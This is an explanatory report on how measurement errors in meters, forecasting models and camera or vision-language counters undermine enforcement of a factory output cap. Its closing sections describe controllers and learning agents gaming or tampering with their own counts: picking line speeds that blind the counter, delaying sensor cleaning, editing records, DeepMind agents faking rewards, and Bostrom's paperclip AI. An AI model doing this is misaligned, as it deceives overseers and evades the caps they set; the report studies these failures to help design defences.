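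These results show that large errors can happen in real buildings, but not how often. The researchers chose recordings with features likely to disturb a meter, so the share that caused errors would be a misleading estimate for ordinary households. The largest errors, up to 2,500%, occurred with small loads such as 29 W. If an error of that size simply added 725 W to the reading, it would matter in a house but would be only about 0.2% of the example plant's average consumption at full speed.

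The field evidence is weak too. The Dutch government gave the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, an answer about 2,934 reports on smart meters collected through the consumer programme Radar. Investigators followed up 2,500 of them and found no meter outside the permitted error. If those investigations would have caught every faulty meter, the true rate of faulty meters among such complaints was probably below about 0.12%. But Leferink's team warns that the standard calibration uses a smooth current and a simple load, so a meter can pass it and still misread pulsed currents.

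Complaints are also a poor way to find meters that read low, because few people complain about a small bill. Netbeheer Nederland's *Reactie netbeheerders op onderzoek* (2023), a reply from the Dutch grid operators, is similarly one-sided. It reports that they found no meters in use that overstated consumption.

Meters have also read low in real use. Leferink's team describes two neighbouring farmers with the same solar panel system, one of whom appeared to generate only 40% as much electricity as the other on sunny days. Interference from the motor drives of the barn's fans had made the meter miss much of the electricity, and replacing the drives solved the problem. The farmers noticed only because they could compare two identical systems. EMPIR's *Smart meters running backwards* (2021) describes a household whose recorded consumption fell below zero while a television was on.

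### Checking the energy check

A factory that uses electricity to check its production count needs to check the electricity meter too, because a meter that reads low can hide an undercount. If the meter in the example plant reads 30% low, about as low as the Hall-sensor meters did, it records 50,000 kWh as 35,000 kWh, which is enough for 7,000 units instead of 10,000.

If a meter reads high when engineers work out the conversion factor, later production estimates can be too low. A meter that reads 60% high will give them 8 kWh per unit instead of 5. Suppose someone then installs a choke that makes the meter accurate, and the production counter freezes. The plant could make 10,500 units a week using 52,500 kWh, which the old factor converts to only about 6,560 units.

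The household tests don't show how large such errors would be in a factory, which may use a different kind of meter. But the barn case is relevant because many factories also use motor drives. A sensible test would compare the plant's meter with a calibrated reference while the plant's own machines are running, and would be repeated after any major equipment change. Between tests, a second meter with a different type of current sensor would help catch errors, because two Rogowski meters might have nearly the same error, as four of the five in the Dutch experiment did.

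### Wear in mechanical meters

According to Leferink's team, the utility companies explained the higher bills differently, arguing that the old disc meters had worn out and had been undercharging customers for years. This is plausible because friction slows a meter that the measured flow has to turn.

Mechanical water meters can also undercount, because friction slows the moving part and, in some designs, water can leak past worn surfaces without turning it. The error tends to be worst at low flow, when the water has little force to overcome the friction. A laboratory can measure the error by running a known volume through an old meter at several flow rates.

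Suppose a worn meter misses 20% of the water at a trickle and 1% at full flow. If a tenth of the water passes at a trickle, the meter misses 2.9% overall, but a test at full flow alone would show 1%. A factory that measures a liquid product with such a meter should therefore test it at the flow rates used in production.

Wear can make some counters read low and others high. A conveyor scale multiplies the weight on a section of belt by the belt's speed, which it may measure with a wheel that rolls along the belt. If the wheel wears down from 200 mm to 194 mm in diameter, it turns more often per metre of belt, and the scale reads about 3% high. Worn switch contacts may bounce more, causing the counter to count a unit twice. Each type of counter needs its own tests because a general allowance for wear could correct some of them in the wrong direction.

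### Faulty inputs to a forecast

A plant might also check its count with software that predicts output from other sensors. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced SensorFault-Bench, a set of tests that measures how much faulty inputs degrade such predictions. The tests use real data on air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area.

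Each model receives 96 hours of readings and predicts the next 6 or 96 hours. The tests add eight kinds of fault to the readings, one at a time, and leave the true future values unchanged. The severity of each fault varies at random from zero to a set limit. For example, drift can shift a reading by up to 0.75 standard deviations, a stuck sensor can repeat one value for up to all 96 hours, and missing data can remove up to half the period. Most faults affect up to half the sensors, but missing data affects all of them.

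The score is the average squared error with faulty inputs, divided by the average squared error with clean inputs. These are the results for four of the seven models when they predicted all seven transformer readings 96 hours ahead:

| Model | Error with clean inputs | Error under its worst fault | Ratio | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.566 | 1.31 | Stuck sensor |
| DLinear | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.25 | Stuck sensor |
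| Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.45 | Stuck sensor |
| GRU | 0.664 | 0.707 | 1.06 | Missing data |

PatchTST was the most accurate model with clean inputs, but DLinear was slightly more accurate when each was tested under its worst fault. GRU, a type of neural network, barely got worse, but its errors were still larger than those of the other two because it was less accurate to begin with. An engineer who compared only the models' errors with clean inputs, or only how much faults increased those errors in relative terms, could choose a poor model.

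The ratios were much higher when the models predicted only the transformer's oil temperature, 6 hours ahead. Under the worst fault, the squared error was 5.6 to 7.5 times as large as with clean inputs. The typical error rose from about 0.14 standard deviations to between 0.33 and 0.40. Recent readings are probably a good guide to the temperature a few hours later, so corrupting them loses a lot of useful information. A forecast of the next few hours of production could have the same weakness.

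Windmann and colleagues also tried seven ways to make the models more robust, but none worked in every case. Training on related faults made the models less sensitive to faults in the traffic data, where stuck sensors and missing readings did the most damage. With the air and wind data, the same training helped in some runs and hurt in others.

The benchmark excludes combinations of faults, and cases in which a controller acts on the forecast and changes what happens next. It also assumes that the sensor for the predicted quantity has no lasting fault. A model trained on a counter that had always read low would learn to predict the low count. The chosen fault severities make the datasets comparable and aren't estimates of how often faults occur.

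### When a wrong reading changes the outcome

Saad Saoud's smart-building simulation also measures how much bad readings affect the outcome. It models 20 zones for 30 days, with a reading every 15 minutes and a ventilation threshold of 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Saad Saoud compared controllers that used imperfect sensors with one given the true values. All faced the same occupancy, weather and random disturbances, so any difference came from the sensors and how the controllers processed their readings.

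Besides the drift tests, Saad Saoud tried 16 combinations of drift and missing readings on each of three controllers, for 48 cases in total. A case counted as materially different from perfect sensing if at least 10% of decisions differed, if the share of time above 1,000 parts per million changed by at least two percentage points, or if a 100-point comfort score fell by at least one point. No case met any of these criteria. With four times the normal drift and 20% of readings missing, the simplest controller made a different decision 5.25% of the time.

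The air-quality criterion was fairly loose. Carbon dioxide was above the threshold 41.3% of the time with perfect sensing and 48.2% of the time with no extra ventilation, so a change of two percentage points would be more than a quarter of the control system's total benefit.

The errors also had a good chance of cancelling out. With normal drift, the simplest controller increased ventilation unnecessarily in 1.31% of decisions and failed to increase it when needed in 1.29%. A room can recover from a missed increase once the ventilation comes on, unlike a plant that has overshot its cap.

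The second controller used the median of the last three readings to reduce noise, but its share of wrong decisions rose from 2.59% to 6.31% because the filter reacted late. The third added checks for implausible readings and did no better than the second. A filter on a production count could delay the stop in the same way.

The simulation does not represent a particular building. Saad Saoud suggests testing a constant bias next instead of random drift, since a bias could keep the reading on the wrong side of the threshold and do more damage. A test for a production cap would also have to run longer than the accounting window, because a small undercount may not affect any decision until the total approaches the limit.

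## Machine-vision counters under changed conditions

A camera can tell apart two touching units that a light beam would count as one, but it needs software that recognises the product, usually a neural network trained on labelled images. Such a network may work very well on the products and lighting in its training images and badly on anything else. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in training and those in use.

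Cameras are already replacing people as counters. According to Deccan Herald, the Karnataka Milk Federation in India has invited bids for AI cameras that count crates on conveyors at three packing stations, and Pakistan's government monitors factory output with a camera system called Digital Eye.

### Detecting and tracking units

The most common machine-vision counter for conveyors works in three steps. First, a detector draws a box around each unit in a video frame and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, such as 0.5. If two boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only one, because both probably mark the same unit. Second, a tracker matches the boxes in each frame to those in the previous frame, so that each unit keeps one identity. Third, the software adds one to the count when a tracked unit crosses a virtual line in the image.

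A machine-vision counter can miss a unit that lies partly behind another, because the software may delete its bounding box as a duplicate. Dust, dim light and belt speed can also push a unit's detection score below the threshold for counting it. With an exposure of 10 ms, the image smears by 5 mm on a belt moving at 0.5 m/s and by 20 mm at 2 m/s. Lowering the threshold recovers some of these units but adds false detections. Because false detections stop a capped line early and get noticed, engineers have a reason to set the threshold too high.

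Tracking fails differently. At 30 frames a second, a unit on the slower belt moves 17 mm between frames and is easy to follow, but at 2 frames a second it moves 250 mm. If the units are also 250 mm apart, each one appears exactly where the one ahead of it was, and the tracker may treat the belt as stationary and count nothing. A unit also goes uncounted if the tracker loses it just before the line and picks it up afterwards as a new one, because no track crosses the line. Software that counts identities instead of crossings would count that unit twice.

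The same tracker can overcount at one video resolution and undercount at another. *Data collection from highways* (2026) reports that a vehicle tracker it tested overcounted on 480-line video at 30 frames a second, recording 59 vehicles, but badly undercounted on 120-line video, recording 30. The tracker's matching failed before its detection did.

*PerfCam* (2025) tested this design on white boxes moving around a circular belt. The detection curves followed the true count with an average error of about 2 to 3% and a few missed boxes. Accuracy fell below 1% for one camera with a low frame rate. Anyone looking at the output would notice that failure, but a 3% undercount would not be obvious. The result for white boxes can't be used to predict the error for a different package.

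The count can also fail if the camera moves. The virtual line has a fixed position in the image, so if a forklift knocks the camera and the line no longer crosses the belt, the count stops even though the detector still finds every unit. Engineers can test for such weaknesses by adding faults to footage whose true count they know. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues released software in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that adds 41 kinds of fault to camera images, at four levels of severity. They built it for road scenes, so a factory would have to select the faults that could happen indoors.

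### Adding up a density map

Where objects are too crowded to put a box around each one, researchers often use a density map. Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Object Counting Across Modalities*, a survey of counting methods, describe the procedure. People mark a dot on every object in the training images, and software spreads each dot into a small blob whose values add up to 1. The network learns to predict this map, D, from the image alone. The count is then the sum over the whole map:

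count = Σ D(x, y)

The size of the blobs is fixed during training, so a larger product or a closer camera can make the sum too high or too low. Small errors also add up. If the map has 10,000 cells and the network overestimates each by 0.001, the count is 10 too high.

A density map covers one photograph, so a conveyor needs a new photograph each time the belt moves the length of the camera's view. If the view is 1 m long but the belt moves 1.03 m between photographs, about 3% of the belt is never photographed.

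Objects piled in a container are even harder to count, because most of them are hidden. *Automated Counting of Stacked Objects in Industrial Inspection* (2026) presents a method that estimates the volume of the pile and the fraction of it that the objects fill. Dividing the filled volume by the volume of one object gives the count. If a new version of the product is 10% smaller by volume than the software assumes, this calculation undercounts by 10%.

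### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text. A plant could send it a photograph of the belt, ask how many boxes the photograph shows, and add the answer to the total. The plant wouldn't have to train a model for each product. But a number alone doesn't show which objects the model counted.

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on drawings of dots and on photographs. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for five of them.

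| Model | Up to 60 dots | Photos of 2–10 objects | Photos of 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 89 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 92 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48 | 67 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52 | 62 | 11 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash counted every set of dots correctly but got only half of the crowded photographs right, so a clean test pattern would be a poor acceptance test for a factory. Jia and colleagues also let the models place a numbered tag on each object and look at the tagged image. The tags seldom improved the answers, but they made the mistakes visible. For every 100 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash missed 14.5 and placed 13.9 tags that were duplicates or marked nothing, so the number of tags was almost right. Some of the misses and extra tags may come from the same error, because a badly placed tag counts as both a missed object and a tag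 on nothing.

For a cap, the direction of the errors matters most. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 older models on images. The best model gave the exact count for 21.9% of questions and came within 10% for 40.5%. The typical answer was often too low, but there were occasional huge overestimates. An engineer would surely filter out an answer of 5,000 boxes in one photograph, and the filter would leave the low answers in place. The weekly total would then lose overestimates that could have offset some of the missing units.

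The direction of the error can also depend on how many objects are in the image. In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), the models overcounted by an average of 1.08 when the image contained no matching objects, and undercounted on average when it contained four or more. A correction worked out on a nearly empty belt would make the undercount on a full belt worse.

*REM* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, found that OpenAI o3's counts averaged 65% of the true number of objects in single images and 73% across several images. At 65%, the example plant could run at full speed all week and record only 6,825 of its 10,500 units, so the cap would never stop it. The model also failed to distinguish similar-looking objects in opposite directions, and nearly all the objects on a production line look alike.

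Some of these errors may come from how the models are trained. *CountVideoBench* (2026) cites research that found that the counts predicted by CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and captions, cluster on a few common values. Captions rarely teach a model to count, and video models have the same problem because they use similar components. A model that kept answering "10" would behave much like a stuck sensor. Mixed products may also cause errors. Guo, Huang and colleagues found in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) that models counted reliably when an image contained one type of shape but failed when it contained several.

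None of these tests used a fixed camera above a uniform belt, which should be an easier scene. Jia and colleagues also ran their models at low reasoning effort, and o3 is now an old model. The figures therefore don't predict how accurate a belt counter would be, but they are a good reason to test one before using it to enforce a cap.

### Average error and signed bias

Researchers usually report the mean absolute error (MAE), which ignores whether each error is too high or too low:

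MAE = average of |predicted − true|

Signed bias keeps the direction:

bias = average of (predicted − true)

Two counters that are both "98% accurate" can affect an output cap differently. If a counter misses 1% of units and counts another 1% twice, the errors cancel on average. When the example plant makes 7,000 units, the recorded count is typically off by about 12 in either direction. If the counter instead misses 2% of units and counts none twice, the plant makes 7,143 units every week before the cap stops it, or about 7,400 too many a year.

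A count with zero error can also hide many mistakes that cancel out. Owusu and Sheshappanavar give the example of an image with ten apples and three tomatoes. A counter that finds seven of the apples and mistakes the tomatoes for apples reports the correct total of ten. In a factory, a counter might miss some units but make up the total by counting reflections in a metal guard. If the guard were replaced and the reflections disappeared, the counter would still miss those units, so an improvement to the line would cause an undercount.

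### A new package

Suppose the example plant's camera finds 99% of units in the old package, with no false detections. The company then introduces a glossier package, and the camera finds only 90%.

| | Old package | New package |
|---|---|---|
| Units recorded on a full day | 1,485 | 1,350 |
| True output when the weekly cap stops the line | 7,071 | 7,778 |
| Excess per week | 71 | 778 |
| Average confidence of the detections | 0.95 | 0.95 |

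The average confidence stays the same because it excludes the missed units. Most of the new packages score 0.95, as before. One in ten reflects a lamp into the camera and scores 0.2, so the software discards its box and leaves the score out of the average. Plotting all the scores, including the discarded ones, would show a new cluster around 0.2, unless the detector drew no box for those packages.

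Recorded daily output falls by 9%, which managers could easily blame on early problems with the new packaging. The plant makes up for it by running about 11 hours longer each week. A second camera with the same model would probably miss the same glossy packages.

The feedstock check would work much better. The plant would use 15,556 kg, enough for 7,778 units, and the discrepancy with the camera's count would be about nine standard deviations in the first week. The discrepancy would disappear if engineers recalculated the conversion factor from the camera's count because of the new package.

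### Tests on new objects and new scenes

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, distinguishes several kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the images change but the right answer for each image stays the same, as when packaging becomes glossier or the lens gets dirty. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes, as when a line starts carrying several products. In a contextual shift, the layout, scale, crowding or background changes, as when a camera moves or a faster line packs units closer together. A single change to a factory can cause all three.

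A severe test of this kind comes from aerial photography. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COBICount*, trained 13 counters on images of buildings and then tested them, without further training, on large vehicles, small vehicles and ships. One widely used counter, P2PNet, had an MAE of 7.5 on buildings and an average of 249 on the three new categories. COBICount, the team's own design, went from 6.6 to 174. Part of the increase may simply reflect images with more objects in them. The ratio of predicted to true objects avoids that problem and also shows the direction of the error. Zheng and colleagues give it for nine of the counters, including these five:

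| Counter | Buildings | Large vehicles | Small vehicles | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLDG-Count | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| P2PNet | 0.96 | 2.96 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| COBICount | 0.97 | 1.78 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| CSRNet | 0.96 | 4.50 | 1.21 | 2.29 |
| Bayesian Loss | 0.89 | 10.30 | 1.81 | 4.02 |

The results on buildings gave no way to predict whether a counter would overcount or undercount vehicles. P2PNet found almost three times too many large vehicles and fewer than half of the small ones. MAE was also a poor guide. On large vehicles, MLDG-Count had the second-lowest MAE of all 13 counters, yet it missed more than half of the total. Its errors were small compared with the other counters' huge overcounts, but it would have been one of the worst choices under a cap.

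All nine counters also undercounted buildings, the objects they had trained on, by 3% to 20%. Even with no change in conditions, the best of them would have let the example plant make its 216 extra units a week.

Much of COBICount's 92% total for ships evidently came from errors that cancelled out. In a separate analysis, only 61% of the ships had one of its detected points within 32 pixels, and only 39% of the points were that close to a ship. These percentages are rougher than the totals because the method of locating the points was approximate.

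Switching from buildings to ships is a far bigger change than switching to a new package. Tests that move from one set of crowd photographs to another are milder, because the object is still a person. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026) reports a mean absolute error (MAE) of 160.3, the lowest among the methods it compares, for a counter trained on ShanghaiTech B and tested on UCF-QNRF. *DCA-MoE* (2026) gives 77.7 and 80.3 for two other counters on the same test images, presumably after training on UCF-QNRF itself. The first error is roughly double the other two, but the comparison is only approximate because the methods differ.

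Crowding is part of the reason. *L2HCount* (2025) attributes the errors of ordinary counters in such tests to the difference in crowd density, and simulates dense crowds from sparse ones during training. In one test, this lowered a measure of squared error from 357.9 to 267.7. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) compared methods on ten transfers, including changes of weather and from one kind of cell to another, and no single method was best on all of them. Since researchers haven't shown any counter to be robust in general, a factory has to test for the changes it expects.

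### How many units to check by hand

The most direct test is an audit sample, in which someone counts the units in randomly chosen stretches of video and compares the result with the recorded count. The auditor has to choose random times rather than random detections, because the list of detections leaves out missed units. The controller shouldn't have access to the times in advance, in case it has learned to exploit the misses.

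The number of units needed follows from the same reasoning as the plutonium formula. Let b be the bias to detect, as a share of output, and s the standard deviation of the error per unit. For a 95% chance of detection and 5% false alarms,

n = (3.29 s / b)²

If a counter is wrong on 2% of units, the standard deviation of its error per unit, s, is about √0.02, or 0.14. Distinguishing a 2% undercount from errors that cancel out therefore requires checking (3.29 × 0.14 / 0.02)², or about 540, units.

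| What the audit has to tell apart | Units to check |
|---|---|
| A perfect counter from one that misses 2% | 149 |
| Errors that cancel from a 2% undercount | 540 |
| A counter that misses 1% from one that misses 2% | 1,550 |

The first row is the smallest because a perfect counter never misses, so a single miss is enough to show that a counter isn't perfect. Perfection is an unrealistic standard for a learned counter.

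These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, such as when a lamp fails for an afternoon. If the auditor watches clips of ten units, and errors within a clip have a correlation of 0.2, the sample has to be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, or about 1,500 units instead of 540. Using more clips with fewer units in each reduces the total number of units needed.

A large change takes much less work to detect. An auditor could check 60 units of the new package, about an hour's output at full speed, and raise an alarm if the counter missed three or more. This check would have about a 95% chance of catching the drop from 99% to 90%, and about a 2% chance of a false alarm if the rate were still 99%. Plants could easily do this every time they change a package.

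The auditor's count also has to be right. People can count boxes on a belt accurately if they slow the video down, but *Automated Counting of Stacked Objects in Industrial Inspection* reports that its method significantly outperformed humans at counting objects in piles. For bulk goods, auditors should count the units before they go into the container.

### Correcting the total from a sample

An audit can also correct the count. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, developed a method for counting birds in radar images and damaged buildings in satellite images, where the detector alone gave totals that were wrong by roughly 149% and 136%. For a factory, it would work as follows. Let g be the recorded count for an hour, f the true count, and G the recorded total for the week. The auditor picks hours at random, with busier hours more likely in proportion to g, and counts the units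 in each. The estimate is

true total ≈ G × average of (f / g)

With the new package, the auditor would find about 1.11 units for each one recorded, and 7,000 × 1.11 gives about 7,780. Statisticians call this importance sampling because it concentrates effort where most of the total is.

For an error of 20%, Perez and colleagues needed about a third as many samples as with purely random sampling. They estimated that their method reduced labour by a factor of 9 to 12, because confirming a detection took 9 seconds, compared with 25.5 seconds to draw a new box. A factory would save less, because an auditor who only confirms existing boxes finds false detections but not missed units. To check for undercounts, the auditor has to watch the whole clip.

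The estimate is unbiased only if every hour with real production has some chance of being picked. If a cloth covers the lens for an hour, that hour's count, g, is zero and the method never picks it. Adding a small number to every hour's count fixes this in theory, but the covered hour would still be picked very rarely, and the estimate would be too low until it was. Perez and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their intervals meant to contain the true count 95% of the time did so at most about 80% of the time, because a few samples with very high ratios account for much of the uncertainty.

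Prediction-powered inference is a newer family of methods that combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. In its simplest form, the auditor picks hours purely at random and adds the average shortfall to the recorded total. For a week of 168 hours,

true total ≈ G + 168 × average of (f − g)

Suppose the auditor checks 20 hours and finds that the camera missed an average of 4.63 units an hour, including idle hours. The corrected total is 7,000 + 168 × 4.63, or about 7,778, with a standard error of about 120 units. Without the camera's counts, the same 20 hours would give a standard error of about 970, because the result would depend heavily on how many idle hours were in the sample. The method gives the right answer on average even if the camera is badly biased, and a bad camera only makes the estimate less precise. A covered lens is also less of a problem, since the covered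 hour is as likely to be sampled as any other.

The correction is valid only for the period from which the auditor drew the sample, so the auditor cannot rely on a correction from March for a package introduced in April.

### Why old calibration data gives no guarantee

Conformal prediction is a popular way to put error bars on a model's output. Suppose engineers count 99 hours of the old package by hand, at 62 units an hour, and rank the camera's errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 2 units, the software reports each new hour's count plus or minus 2. Whatever the model, this interval provably contains the true count at least 95% of the time if the new hour is exchangeable with the old ones. Exchangeable means that the new hour could just as well have been one of the original 99.

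This condition no longer holds with the new package. The camera now misses about six units an hour, and it misses two or fewer in only about 5% of hours. The software still prints the "95%" interval, which is wrong in about 19 hours out of 20.

However they are analysed, records for the old package can't establish how accurately a camera will count a new one. Suppose two plants have identical records for the old package, but the camera will detect 99% of the new packages at one plant and 90% at the other. A method that uses only the old records will give both plants the same error bars, so narrow error bars will be wrong for at least one of them. Unlabelled video of the new package isn't enough by itself, because a lower count could mean that the camera missed more packages or that the plant produced fewer.

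Engineers can do better if they assume a pure covariate shift. They could then give extra weight to old images that resemble the new ones. This requires the old data to include enough such images, and it won't include any of a package designed after the data was collected.

Perez and colleagues found that old calibrations can work poorly on new data. For each radar station, they fitted a correction to 15 days from one year and applied it to the other years. Fewer than ten days of fresh samples per station gave a better estimate.

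A shift detector warns that conditions have changed but doesn't estimate the error. It compares recent images, or the network's internal description of them, with a reference set, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. It would probably detect a new package on the first day. It would also react to a harmless change in floor colour, and operators might learn to ignore its alarms. If the detector compares each week with the week before, dust can build up for a year without an alarm, so the reference should stay fixed until an audit has confirmed the count. The Karnataka tender specifies simpler alerts for unusual counts, idle conveyors and human interference. An alert for unusual counts would catch the 9% fall in the example only if its limits were tight.

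After a confirmed shift, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on images of the new package that people have labelled from scratch. Self-training avoids this work by using the old model's detections as labels, but every package the old model missed appears in the training data as background. The new model would learn to treat the glossy packages as background too, and would still score well on any test labelled in the same way.

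## Controllers that influence their own count

The controller of an automated plant sets the line speed, routes the goods and may also schedule cleaning and repairs, so its decisions affect how well the counter works. If undercounting lets the plant sell more, software that searches for the most profitable settings will tend to find settings that make the counter miss units, even if nobody designed it to evade the cap.

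### Bypassing, degrading and editing

A controller can lower the count in three ways. It can send goods down a lane that has no sensor. It can run the plant in a way that makes the sensor miss units. Or it can edit the count directly, if it can write to the memory where the count is stored.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, makes similar distinctions. The reward is a number that another program calculates, often from sensor readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with that program or its output from tampering with the information it receives. Editing the record is an example of the first kind, and degrading the sensor is an example of the second. Bypassing is closer to what the paper calls gaming, because the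 sensor correctly reports the goods that reach it but was put in the wrong place.

Each route needs a different remedy. Engineers can prevent bypassing by putting the counter where all goods have to pass, and they can prevent editing by making the record read-only for the controller. They can't completely prevent degrading, because the controller has to be able to change the line speed to do its job.

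### A line speed at which the counter misses more

Suppose the example plant's controller can choose between four line speeds, and the counter misses a different share of units at each. It misses the most at 55 units an hour, because at that speed units from two feeder lanes often reach the belt together and touch.

| Line speed | Share missed | True output when the cap stops the line | Running time per week |
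|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units an hour | 0.5% | 7,035 | 156 hours |
| 50 units an hour | 1% | 7,071 | 141 hours |
| 55 units an hour | 6% | 7,447 | 135 hours |
| 62.5 units an hour (full speed) | 3% | 7,216 | 115 hours |

With an accurate counter, the plant would make 7,000 units a week at any of these speeds, since even the slowest could produce 7,560. Speed therefore affects weekly output only by changing u, the share of units the counter misses, in N = L/(1 − u).

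A controller rewarded for units sold will settle on 55 units an hour, where that share is highest, even if it has no information about the counter. A simple program that tried each speed for a week and kept the one with the highest reward would reach that speed within a month. The plant would then make 447 units too many every week.

This also changes how engineers should test a counter. If they test it equally at all four speeds, they will measure an average undercount of 2.6%, but the plant will run with an undercount of 6%. The safety margin has to cover the worst setting the controller can reach, so this plant has to stop at a recorded count of 6,580. When a controller can choose among thousands of combinations of speed, spacing and routing, engineers may have trouble finding the worst one by testing, but the controller's weekly search may still reach it.

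The problem arises because the reward and the cap depend on different counts. If engineers reward the controller for recorded units instead of sold ones, every speed earns the same 7,000, and a small penalty for feedstock use makes 45 units an hour the best choice because that speed uses the least. The controller might then prefer settings that overcount, but overcounting doesn't break the cap and is usually noticed. But the plant's owners would still profit from uncounted units, so they have a reason to base the reward on sales.

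A controller can also degrade a sensor by not maintaining it. If it schedules the cleaning of the counter's lens, it may learn that sales are higher in weeks when the lens is dirty, and delay the cleaning. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a test platform for such problems in *REALab*. They say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to maintain a measuring device, so they measure how wrong the readings are instead. A regulator could also measure the counter's error rather than try to decide whether the controller tampered with it.

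### When interference pays

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. They draw the possible causes and effects as a diagram of arrows. The agent can have an instrumental goal to cause an event only if a path of arrows leads from its decisions through the event to its reward, and even then it might not have one.

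A count has to depend on the controller's decisions, because it measures what the controller makes. But those decisions should not affect the counter's accuracy. Read-only access stops the controller from editing the count, but in the example above, the controller can still affect accuracy by changing the line speed, which also changes output.

One solution they propose is to calculate the reward from the full history of actions and observations, not only the latest observation. Software that enforces a cap could apply this idea by logging the line speed with each count. At 55 units an hour, it would divide the recorded 7,000 by 0.94 to get the true total of 7,447. This works only if somebody has measured the miss rate at every speed the controller uses.

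Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent has less reason to corrupt a reading it needs for its own decisions. If the controller uses the cap's counter to plan deliveries, a wrong count makes its plans worse. A separate counter used only for the cap lacks this small protection, so it needs better physical and software security than one the controller relies on.

### Bostrom's paperclip counter

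The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes nearly the opposite problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI is never certain enough of its count to stop. Suppose a very powerful AI's only goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. After making and counting them, it still can't rule out that it hallucinated some of them or has false memories. Another check would make success slightly more certain, and the AI has no other goal, so it keeps checking and building equipment to check with. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, makes the same argument with ten paperclips.

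Let success be worth 1, and let ε be the probability that the count is wrong. Stopping now has an expected value of 1 − ε. If another check would halve ε, it would raise the expected value to 1 − ε/2. The gain of ε/2 shrinks with every check but never reaches zero. If the goal is to make at least a million paperclips, making spares has a similar effect.

One reply is to limit the goal by penalizing effort. If the initial doubt is 1% and the penalty for each check is a thousandth of the value of success, the AI stops after three checks, because the gain from a fourth would be smaller than the penalty. This relies on the penalty covering everything people care about. An AI penalized only for using electricity might still take over farmland for its counting equipment.

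Another reply is to have the AI satisfice, or accept any result that is good enough. If the example plant's controller has to be 99% sure of having made 7,000 units, and its count has a standard deviation of 79 units, it will aim for 7,184. Requiring 99.99% raises the target only to 7,294. Ordinary measurement error therefore doesn't lead to endless production, but making more units can't remove doubt about whether the AI's memory works at all.

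But "good enough" doesn't exclude extreme plans, because an AI that checks forever also meets the 99% standard. As a refinement, the AI can choose at random among the acceptable plans. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) cites a theoretical result that random choice significantly reduces losses when the reward is wrong in only a small fraction of situations. In the line-speed example, all four speeds produce at least 7,000 units, so choosing among them at random would reduce the average excess from 447 units a week to 192.

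An external production cap avoids part of Bostrom's problem because it stops the line no matter how certain the AI is, but it doesn't limit the resources the AI uses to check its count. Bostrom's argument is a thought experiment about an AI with a single goal and enormous power, so it offers little evidence of how often a present-day controller would overproduce.

### Buckets, blocks and diamonds

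Leike and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, built small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In one of them, an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps onto a cell containing a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

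The team trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket, which earned them a high reward but a poor hidden score. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test can seem unfair, since the agent cannot know that the bucket isn't a sprinkler system. The controller in the line-speed example likewise cannot tell whether higher sales come from a better process or a worse count. Leike and colleagues also note that an agent gains by overcoming obstacles to its reward but has no incentive to correct a reward that is too generous.

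REALab, also from DeepMind, puts the reward into a simulated three-dimensional world. The distance between two blocks stores the number, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes its own reward. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), agents collected small apples worth 1 point and a large one worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the stored number was ever off by more than 10.

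| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, plus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Decoupled approval (the better of two versions) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a reward the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The agents in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. The standard agents went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples.

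The penalty's failure is the most useful result for a factory. The researchers had trained a neural network to recognise tampering and checked its accuracy on a separate agent. When the agent received the reward and penalty directly instead of through the blocks, tampering fell from 84% to 2%. The penalty probably failed because the agent could corrupt it along with the reward. A plant could make the same mistake by sending its tampering alarms through a computer that the controller can change.

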